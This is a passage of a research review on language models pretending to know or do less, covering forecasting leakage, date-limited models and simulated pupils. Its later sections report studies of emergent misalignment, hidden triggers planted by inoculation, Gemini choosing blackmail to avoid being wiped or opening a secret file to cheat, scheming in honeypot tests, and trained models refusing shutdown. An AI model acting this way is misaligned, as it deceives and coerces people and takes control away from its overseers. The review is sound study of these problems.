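Economists have devised several such comparisons. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the economic growth figure first published for each quarter and told it not to use later information. They then checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, meaning actual growth minus what professional forecasters had expected. After adjusting for current, past and expected growth, they found that each percentage point of surprise went with an estimate 0.16 to 0.27 points higher for the current quarter. The relationship disappeared without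 those adjustments, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

They also found that Claude often got the release dates of statistics wrong by a few days. For a typical past date, it was likely to misidentify some major statistics as already released. A model can therefore use information too early even while trying to follow the instruction.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) compared two prompts that differed only in the date. One gave today's date as May 15, 2005, and the other put it in February 2030. Both gave the same figures for the latest interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for the interest rate a year later. The model was told to use these figures but no other knowledge from after May 2002. A model that followed this instruction would use no other knowledge of either 2005 or 2030, so its forecasts should be the same. None of the three open models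 they tested passed this test.

In one reply to the 2005 version, Kimi-K2 based its argument entirely on the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s and forecast a rate of 5.0%, which was the actual rate a year later. One correct forecast doesn't prove leakage, and a model might also react to the year 2030 for other reasons. The researchers partly checked for such reactions by trying many future dates with a recent cutoff, and found mostly small differences.

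They also point out that a model's record on past questions may overstate how well it will forecast new events, even if it never recalls an outcome. A model has read far more about the world of 2005 than about the weeks before a forecast it makes today.

### Hiding names and dates

Masking removes names, dates and other identifying details from a text, and is meant to stop the model from connecting the text with what it learned in training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening remarks of company earnings calls. From one masked text about delayed shipments, design centres and a large unnamed order, GPT-4o still correctly identified the company as the furniture company Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

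GPT-4o recognised the company in 66% of calls from large companies and 31% of calls from small ones. It always recognised Apple, Meta and Microsoft. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o uses what it knows about a company's later fortunes, but it means masking can't be relied on to prevent this.

Models are less likely to identify a company from a shorter masked text. From a single masked headline, GPT-4o identified companies in the largest tenth only 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing. But heavy masking also removes information that a forecaster needs. If the forecasts are then poor, researchers can't tell whether the model is bad at forecasting or the masked text left out too much.

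### Waiting for new events

Li and colleagues recommend testing models only on events after their training cutoffs. This is the most reliable method for judging an existing model, but it is slow, and the newest models have the fewest usable questions. Comparing several models fairly requires events later than all their cutoffs. Small samples can also hide large differences. With 50 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by about seven percentage points.

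A model's stated training cutoff isn't always the real one. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) notes that models sometimes give specific information about events after their stated cutoff, and *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports signs of leakage around the cutoff of GPT-5.5. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the real cutoff from a model's month-by-month accuracy on financial facts.

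Web search can show a model answers it is not supposed to know. Forecasters often let a model search for background, so researchers who test it after the event try to restrict the search to older pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions and found that the filters often let through pages updated after the question opened, which made the forecasts look much better than they were.

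### Training on text up to a date

Several teams have trained models only on text from before a chosen date, because a model can't recall events that are absent from its training data. If the filtering works, the model actually has no information about anything later.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a larger model on text in date order and saved a copy for each year, which avoids training a new model for every date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, went back much further with TypewriterLM. The table also includes Talkie-1930, another historical model, and gives accuracy on easy school science questions.

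| Model | Weights | Training text ends | Amount of text (tokens) | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, newest version | 1.3 billion | 2024 | 100 billion | 49.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues' model, newest version | 4 billion | 2024 | 1 trillion | 54.4% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion | 55.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model | 4 billion | No deliberate limit | Not date-filtered | 81.8% |

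Across seven benchmarks, Kelly and colleagues' model averaged 58.1% and Gemma 69.2%. The date limit can't explain much of this gap, because the newest version of their model was trained on text up to the end of 2024. Kelly and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to scale, so a large developer could probably build a much better model with a 2015 cutoff. For earlier periods there may not be enough text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) had only 3.1 billion words of pre-1918 Polish for training.

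These models are weak, which limits what researchers can learn from them. DatedGPT does no better than guessing on a standard collection of university and professional exam questions. Its forecasts show what a small model could have predicted in 2015. To find out how well its best model forecasts, a company would have to train that model again for each date.

Date-limited models offer a cleaner measure of look-ahead bias than comparing GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek, because two versions can share the same design and size. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT judge whether 61,290 news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. When the version from the year before judged each headline, a judgement one standard deviation more favourable went with a 0.283% higher return the next day. When the 2024 version judged all the headlines, the return was 0.330% higher. They found a similar rise in Kelly and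 colleagues' model, but not in ChronoGPT, an older and weaker family.

Later knowledge can get into a model even when its training texts are selected by publication date. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and catalogue entries, which Luo and colleagues had to remove. Post-training can also introduce later knowledge, because its sample answers usually come from present-day people or models. Luo and colleagues and Yan and colleagues therefore allowed only answers whose words all appeared in a source document of the right period, apart from common function words. Even so, Luo and colleagues don't claim to have removed all leakage, and they report that Talkie-1930 correctly names the US president of 1936.

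True ignorance of later events also doesn't make a model good at writing like someone from its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, such as what an Indian nationalist historian would have written in 1922 about British education policy. Talkie-1930 did best among open models when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the authentic answer and to false or anachronistic ones. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models trained on later texts did better than the historical ones, although none was fully convincing.

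## Playing someone who knows or can do less

A model trained only on old text lacks later facts. A model playing a nine-year-old also has to do without skills it normally uses, such as subtracting correctly.

Simulated pupils let trainee teachers practise without risk to real children, and developers try out a lesson, a test question or an AI tutor before any child sees it. Programmers have built such pupils for decades, but the early ones relied on hand-written rules, so someone had to anticipate every possible error (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025, *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*). Language models avoid that work and converse far more naturally. Readers of fiction may similarly want to talk to a character who doesn't yet know how the story ends.

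A language model can sound like a child more easily than it can reproduce a child's mistakes. Raphael, a simulated third-grader, works out 325 − 74 as 351 because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A faithful simulation has to make this error wherever his method produces it, and still get 18 − 9 right. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the term "competence paradox" for how hard it is to get a highly capable model to do this. It argues that getting a simulated pupil's knowledge right should take priority over making the pupil seem realistic.

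### A reading test that models pass too easily

Researchers need real pupils' answers to check a simulated pupil properly. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 to questions about texts they had read. The researchers told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the pupil might not always be right. Each simulated pupil got the same questions as one real pupil.

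This comparison included about half of the real pupils, who answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian changed the results by less than a point for the two models tested with it.

The models also failed to reproduce the differences between pupils. Balog and Bakken compared the spread of scores in the two groups using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

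JSD = ½ Σ P(x) log( P(x) / M(x) ) + ½ Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / M(x) )

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of real and simulated pupils with score x, and M(x) is the average of the two shares. The result is 0 if the two score distributions are identical, and it rises as they overlap less. It was 0.006 between the two halves of the real pupils. For the models' simulated pupils, it was between 0.634 and 0.773, which is worse than the 0.518 for random guessing.

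This is true even though guessing averaged only 37.8%, further from the real average than any model's. Guessers' scores vary widely with luck, so many fall in the same range as weaker pupils' scores. The models' scores cluster near 100%, which few pupils reach.

### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's remedy resembles SimToM, which deletes what a character doesn't know before asking about the character. The model first reads the text and writes down a few short statements from it, then answers from those statements alone.

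In one version, the model picks up to four statements before it sees any question, like a child who reads the text once. In the other, it picks up to two statements for each question, like a child who scans the text for the answer. The limits come from psychologists' estimates that adults can hold about four items in working memory, and children no more than that. The table gives results for two of the six models. The last column shows how closely the questions hard for the simulated pupils matched those hard for real ones.

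| Simulated pupils | Gap in average accuracy | Difference in spread (JSD) | Correlation in question difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 points | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, prompt only | 28.5 | 0.713 | 0.290 |
| Same, two statements per question | 23.8 | 0.470 | 0.454 |
| Same, four statements per text | 3.1 | 0.086 | 0.304 |
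| Gemini-3.7-Flash, prompt only | 29.8 | 0.773 | 0.246 |
| Same, two statements per question | 28.1 | 0.668 | 0.285 |
| Same, four statements per text | 9.1 | 0.120 | 0.236 |

With four statements per text, all six models came much closer to the real pupils' average and spread. The simulated pupils made about the right number of mistakes, but often on different questions from the real pupils. Random guessing matched the real pupils' pattern of mistakes better than the four-statement version of any model. This is probably because a guesser has an even chance on a true-or-false question and a poor one on a question with several boxes to tick, and real pupils also found the tick-box questions hardest.

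Making more mistakes accounts for much of the improvement in spread. Turning randomly chosen correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B into wrong ones until its average matched the pupils' lowered its JSD to 0.102, compared with 0.093 for the four-statement version. Keeping four statements chosen at random from a list of twelve also worked about as well as letting the model choose the four most important.

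Balog and Bakken claim only that limiting how much a model retains makes its results more like children's, not that the model reads as a child does. With only four statements to work from, the model truly lacks the information in the rest of the text. A real pupil, however, may remember the right sentence but misunderstand it.

An earlier study, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, found that models could lower their performance to suit a child character. It also points out that researchers sometimes judge models weak at a task they can do well with a better prompt, which is partly true here. When the prompt described a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the real average, and its correlation in question difficulty rose to 0.340. The same prompt had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B.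 Some models can evidently lower their scores on request, but getting the same questions wrong as a child would is much harder.

### When a simulated pupil knows too much

Raphael is a simulated pupil in a system that teachers use to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking. The model plays him from a written profile, which states what he knows, which mistakes he makes and that he does not learn the correct method during the conversation. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studies how such simulations break down and uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a model shows knowledge or skill beyond the pupil's profile.

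They examined 130 conversations between human teachers and three simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil utterances in total. Human annotators had marked 488 of these as violations of the profile. The main kinds look like this in Raphael's case:

| Kind of violation | What the model did | What the profile required |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge leakage | Took 30 from 325 and got 295 | 315, by Raphael's method |
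| Metacognition leakage | Explained that it had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit | Confidence that the method was right |
| Under-competence | Said it didn't know what 120 − 70 was | 150, by Raphael's method |

Knowledge leakage made up 66.9% of the violations in Raphael's subtraction lesson, 55.4% in a science lesson and 36.5% in an addition lesson. Metacognition leakage made up between 7.7% and 12.4%. In all three lessons, the simulated pupils failed most often by showing too much competence, although this accounted for less than half of the violations in the addition lesson. These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils break their profiles, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least one violation.

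They then tested whether the same questions would cause violations again. They took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science lessons, where GPT-5.3-chat had played the pupil, and put the teacher's question from each case to five model configurations in four ways, always including the pupil's profile. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat violated the profile again.

| What came before the question | Subtraction | Science |
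|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The original conversation, included in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, as separate messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model's own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that testing simulated pupils with single questions may not be enough. That is sensible, but the way they chose the cases probably exaggerates the difference. GPT-5.3-chat had already failed at exactly these points in these conversations, so restoring the conversation restores the conditions of the failure. The original conversations may also contain earlier slips by the simulated pupil, which a model would tend to continue. Both effects should be weaker in a new conversation, and failure rates there were lower. But selection is unlikely to explain everything, because the single question gave the lowest rates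 in four of the five configurations, and most of those four had not produced the original failures.

### Are more capable models better or worse at this?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models are better at playing someone less capable. In the reading test, GPT-5.4 was less like a real pupil than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini-3.7-Flash was less like one than Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. But Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally violated the profile less often. More reasoning effort slightly lowered GPT-5.5's violation rate on single questions but raised it in conversations.

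The prompts probably explain most of the disagreement. The reading prompt includes the pupil's age and a warning that the pupil may make mistakes, but it doesn't specify which ones. Being good at following instructions therefore helps a model little, and being better at reading makes its answers less like the pupils'. Raphael's profile, by contrast, describes a procedure, which a model good at following complicated instructions can apply to 325 − 30 to get the wrong answer, 315.

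The studies also measure different things. Balog and Bakken compare models with real children, while Xu and colleagues compare them with a written description. A model could follow Raphael's profile perfectly and still not behave like any real child. In the reading test, every model already read better than the pupils, so any further gain in accuracy counted against it.

A third study fits this explanation. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, told seven models to play a pupil who had given a particular wrong answer, but did not tell them the misconception behind it. Suppose the pupil adds ½ and ¼ by adding the tops and bottoms separately. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback: targeted feedback that addressed this misconception, misaligned feedback that addressed a different one, or generic feedback that only said the answer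 was wrong. The researchers measured how selectively the model corrected itself:

selective flip score = F_T − ½ (F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched in 96%, 94% and 93% of cases, for a score of 0.02. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B switched in 73%, 68% and 59%, for a score of 0.09. The better a model was at solving the problem after being told only that its answer was wrong, the less the content of the feedback mattered. The models apparently treated any correction as a cue to solve the problem themselves.

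When asked to explain the wrong answer first, some stronger models could describe a misconception that fit it, but they still abandoned the misconception after any feedback. Having the misconception in the context may therefore not be enough. Raphael's profile also specifies that he keeps to his method when a teacher tries to correct him.

The score assumes that a pupil who is told only that their first answer was wrong should not then reach the right one. Do and colleagues did not test this assumption on real pupils, some of whom would surely look again and find their mistake.

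Researchers could test whether more capable models imitate a pupil worse when the prompt states only the pupil's age, but better when it includes a detailed profile based on the pupil's earlier answers. They would give the same models the same test with each prompt and compare the results with the pupil's later answers. The test questions should be a random sample, not ones that a model has already failed.

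Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something close to the second prompt in *Embracing Imperfection*. Their method uses a student's work on 40 past programming tasks to build a record of which concepts the student has mastered. It uses the record to predict how the student will do on a new task, then writes a solution with the predicted mistakes and revises it. In a test with 15 students, GPT-4o was 94% accurate at predicting whether a student would solve a task, compared with at most 47% when it used past work in simpler ways. The detailed record helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet less, raising its accuracy only from 61% to 65%. Weaker students were harder to simulate, since a correct solution is easier to produce than one particular person's mistake.

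### Training a model to be a pupil

Part of the difficulty may come from post-training, which teaches a model to be one consistent and helpful character. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared models before and after this stage. The earlier versions predicted what people would say next in a conversation more accurately and gave more varied replies, but they sometimes wandered off the subject. Results were best when the earlier version wrote several replies and the post-trained version chose among them. The conversations were general, so it is unclear whether this method would also produce more realistic mistakes in arithmetic.

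Developers can also train a model to play a pupil. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of simulated pupils who corrected themselves only after targeted feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's selective flip score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose by 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning that rewarded switching answers after targeted feedback and penalised it otherwise raised the scores further in most cases. Much of the improvement carried over from one set of problems to the other.

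In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on records of real students. They first trained a model with four billion weights on many students' work, then made a separate version for each of 60 students using that student's records. The table compares these versions with GPT-5.4, which received each student's history in its prompt.

| Subject | Match with the student's own response: GPT-5.4 | StudentSim | Correct response after guidance: GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
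|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Writing in English | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The first measure in chess is how often the simulator chose the move the player actually made. Training raised this rate a lot, but the gain in the other two subjects was small.

The second measure is harder to interpret because it is based on whether the simulator reached the correct answer, not whether the student would have. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance for the study, so there was no real student's reaction to compare with. A simulated student that drops its mistake after any hint would score very well, although Do and colleagues count that behavior as a failure.

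Yang and colleagues also trained a chess tutor with a simulator as the pupil. Experienced players found no misleading errors in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil. But only the first tutor's training also penalised explanations that misdescribed the board, so the choice of pupil may not explain the difference.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning tries to remove selected knowledge from a model's weights, which a prompt cannot change. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, applied it to Mistral-7B using multiple-choice questions about Python programming. For each question the model was to forget, they replaced the right answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards those. They also trained it on other questions to preserve the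 rest of its knowledge.

The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to around 75% when the unlearning covered 10% of the questions on the chosen topics, and below 50% when it covered 40% or more. The researchers then retaught the model, using either the original answers or explanations from another language model acting as a coach. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy. In one case, the model had answered that a Python keyword hides an error message for security. After the coach's explanation, it correctly answered that the keyword links the message to the error that caused it.

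The method can lower a model's accuracy by degrees, which is useful for simulating pupils at different levels. It is less clear that the result resembles a beginner, because Song and colleagues did not compare the model's mistakes with those of real students. They describe its responses as more like a novice's than those of prompted models, yet they list a comparison with prompting as future work. A drop in accuracy also does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge, since training it towards wrong answers could instead teach it to withhold the right ones. To help tell these apart, researchers could compare how fast the model relearns the material with how fast another model learns it for the first time.

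### Characters who don't know how the story ends

A model playing a character from a novel can also reveal events that the character hasn't lived through yet. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 10,895 interview questions, each set at one point in the story, for 14 characters from four series of novels. In its opening example, a model playing Harry Potter in his fifth year at school mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which takes place years later. As with forecasts under a pretended cutoff, the model has already learned about the later events in training.

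The questions test several limits on what a character knows:

- **Future events.** First-year Harry should be puzzled when an interviewer asks how he felt about taking an enchanted car to school, because this happens in his second year.
- **Presence and absence.** Asked at Christmas in their first year whether they saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak, Ron should say yes and Hermione should say no.
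- **General knowledge of the past.** Second-year Harry should be able to say who Dobby is.
- **False premises.** Asked how he joined Slytherin, Harry should answer that he is in Gryffindor.

GPT-4o and other leading models of the time made many such errors. Some of these may come from the question rather than the model's weights, since asking about the enchanted car reveals that the journey will happen. A model that plays along may be accepting the interviewer's premise, much as a sycophantic model accepts a user's opinion. "Who is your wife?" is a cleaner test, because the model has to supply the name Ginny.

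Ahn and colleagues reduced the errors, but did not eliminate them, by having the model work out separately whether an event lies in the character's future and whether the character was there. As in the tests with Sally and Noor, the model did better when it established what the character knew before answering as that character.

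## Shaping conduct through the character, situation and audience a model imagines

When a user asks a language model to play Harry Potter, it plays him for that conversation. The Assistant is also a character, but developers train it into the model's weights, so the model plays it unless asked to play someone else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that viewing the Assistant as a character explains much of what AI assistants do.

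According to one account, a model learning to predict text also learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and science-fiction robots. Post-training, on this account, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

On this view, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If a developer trains a model to give reply y to prompt x, the model shifts towards the sort of character who would say y in response to x. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think is too strong, the idea is that training works like Bayes' rule:

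P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character)

### Evidence for the persona selection model

Some evidence comes from training on a narrow task that unintentionally changes a model's behavior elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, for instance claiming that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is more likely than most people to hold vicious opinions, so a model that learns to imagine such a person may express those opinions too. In a similar case, a model that learned to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

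Statements about a character can have the same effect as examples of its behaviour. One model was trained on many sentences saying that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin's replies. When told to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Assistants also behave like characters from their training text. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning trace with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard aim of a dangerous AI in stories. Post-training seems unlikely to have taught it this plan.

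Activations provide a third kind of evidence. In a version of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found an activation pattern they could use to strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make this evidence look stronger than it is.

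Some mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, don't fit any human character. Marks and colleagues compare these to a novelist's errors, which end up in a character's speech because the novelist doesn't know better. That is plausible, but it makes their account harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a language model portraying a good character badly.

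### An agent behind the character, or only an engine

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain all of the model's behavior. On one view, the model is an agent with alien aims that only plays the Assistant and might one day stop. This view is usually pictured as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On the opposite view, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and only the Assistant has aims.

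In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude will solve a simple problem about dice (heads) or work out how to poison a city's water supply (tails). The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%.

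This is the user's turn and the coin is fair, so a pure text predictor should give both outcomes equal probability, regardless of which task Claude gets. But the result doesn't show that an agent is behind the Assistant. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or those preferences may affect all the text it writes.

Better evidence against the operating-system view would be a model that steered its text towards the same outcome whichever character it was writing, even though none of the characters wanted that outcome. If suppressing the activations that represent the Assistant's traits also removed all goal-directed behaviour, there would be little left for a hidden agent to explain. Even then, an intermediate case is possible. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The whole system would then pursue engagement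 although no character wanted it, and this would require only a very simple switching mechanism.

Switching characters also matters when a model simulates ignorance. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, who knows the results but pretends not to, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both might give the same replies, but only Alice would be lying. Similarly, Marks and colleagues would rather train a model to say that it can't reveal its confidential instructions than to say it doesn't know them, because rewarding the false answer might teach the model that the Assistant is a liar.

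### The same code, with and without a request

If insecure code changes the Assistant because of what it implies about the author, a developer should be able to prevent the change by giving the author an innocent reason for writing it. Suppose that, without being asked, a malicious programmer inserts a flaw half the time and an honest one 1% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the user has asked for a flaw and both programmers would supply one 90% of the time, a flawed program leaves the odds unchanged.

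In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of training data that contained the same insecure code. In one set, users asked for help with ordinary coding tasks. In the other, they asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Earlier work had shown that training on the first set made models broadly misaligned, but GPT-4.1 models trained on the second gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions.

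The request did not remove the problem completely. When the researchers reworded the test questions to sound like a teacher preparing materials, the same models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. One model, when asked about gender roles, replied that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the teacher's wording alone did not cause them. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

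Inoculation prompting turns this into a general method. Developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained it with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code greatly reduced the resulting emergent misalignment.

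Inoculation trains a model on answers that fit an instruction added to the prompt, and developers hope that the behaviour will disappear when the instruction is removed. This is almost the reverse of consistency training, which pairs a prompt containing a cue with the answer the model gives without the cue.

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the training text less surprising to the model. The training loss for a token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gives it, so the loss is about 4.6 at 1% and about 0.1 at 90%. An instruction that makes Spanish likely leaves little loss to reduce, so training does less to make the model speak Spanish everywhere. Two results support this explanation. A similar instruction that didn't mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment, and after the researchers had taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You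 are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish.

This account and the persona selection model mostly predict the same results, because a reply is unsurprising when it fits the character the prompt describes. *Inoculation Prompting* reports a result that neither easily explains. Training on odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused some misalignment, and the instruction about an evil assistant reduced it. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats even these answers as signs of ill intent.

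An instruction that fails to elicit a trait should inoculate poorly against it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier evidence for this and reports that instructions meant to elicit harmful advice often failed, perhaps because the models refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can also leave a trait hidden until a cue triggers it. They trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. When they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten models made the claim at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers put the instruction back during testing, the nine models in which inoculation had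 worked made the claim close to 100% of the time. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" led some of them to claim to be Hitler again.

In another test, GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code gave misaligned answers when told "You are a direct, honest assistant". The same words did not have this effect on models that had not seen the insecure code. The inoculated models seem to have learned a second, nastier character, which can be brought out by a broader range of cues than the instruction that was supposed to contain it. The request therefore does not account for the bad behaviour and leave the Assistant unchanged.

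Anthropic has used inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, where Dubiński and colleagues presume its models learn from their own replies. Training a model on its own replies seems to help. GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers was misaligned about 12% of the time when given the exact inoculation prompt again, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment, though this did not hold for every model tested. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes leaving the inoculation prompt out of training examples known to be clean, so that the model is also trained to behave well without it.

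### A trap, a test, a puzzle or a game

A model uses its context to infer its situation as well as its character, and the situation can change what counts as good conduct. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied this in 2026 with three sets of artificial scenarios. Gemini often behaved unethically in them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to.

In one scenario, Gemini manages a clinic's patient records, which are missing some data and must be complete before an audit. In another, it must guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but could open the file that contains it. In a third, it plays Alex, an AI that learns from emails that a manager called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Alex. Alex can stop Kyle only by blackmailing him.

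Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning trace clearly described the scenario as artificial as when it didn't, even though people often assume that models behave better when they notice a test. Its behavior depended on the kind of artificial scenario it described.

| Gemini's description of the situation | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap or an attempt to trick it | Avoided |
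| A safety test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role play | More |

In one trace, the model described the details about Kyle as "a classic puzzle setup" and blackmail as the solution. Its actions would be easier to defend if it really were playing a game, just as we don't condemn an actor for a stage murder. But it might treat a real situation as a game too.

The researchers say their results give no direct evidence of cause and effect. Gemini might settle on an action first and then describe the scenario in a way that excuses it. The comparison also pools different scenarios. Guessing a number looks more like a puzzle than managing patient records does, so if Gemini cheats more in the guessing game for some other reason, describing a scenario as a puzzle would still correlate with cheating. Comparing descriptions within a single scenario would help. One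 of the researchers has since said that telling Gemini it is in an alignment test eliminates the unethical behaviour in these scenarios, which suggests that how it interprets the situation affects what it does.

Models can therefore behave better or worse in artificial tests than in real use. Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, instead gave Gemini coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code, where it rarely suspected a test. Gemini did not scheme under the original prompts. It sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the researchers changed the prompt, for example by giving it a hidden goal or encouraging it to pursue goals.

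### What a model takes itself to be

A model's picture of its situation includes a picture of itself, and "I" can refer to the weights, the Assistant or one running conversation. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to adopt different meanings of "I". They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that defined what "I" referred to, what would count as the same individual, and when that individual would end. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgements.

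The researchers then described proposals that would end one thing and keep everything else the same, such as deleting the weights or replacing the goal. They also asked whether an identical deployment running elsewhere was the model itself. Before training, the models said yes less than 1% of the time.

| What "I" refers to | Increase in refusals to end it (percentage points) | "The identical deployment is me" |
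|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 | 70% |
| The running process and its context | 52 | 0% |
| The model family | 27 | 39% |
| The goal | 8 | 80% |
| The preferences | 24 | 83% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became more willing to end things they had not learned to identify with. Models that identified with their weights objected to losing them, but they agreed to a shutdown that deleted their own copy 74% of the time if an identical deployment took over, compared with 18% if an unrelated model did.

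The training text described what would end these models but did not state that being ended was bad. They must have picked up that idea elsewhere. Under the persona selection model, an obvious source is human writing, where most characters want to survive. However, the models refused only by picking from a list of options in hypothetical scenarios, which is very different from resisting a real shutdown.

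A line in the prompt can also change how a model identifies itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models favour their own name and maker. Telling a model that it was a rival, such as telling Qwen it was Llama, weakened this preference and sometimes reversed it.

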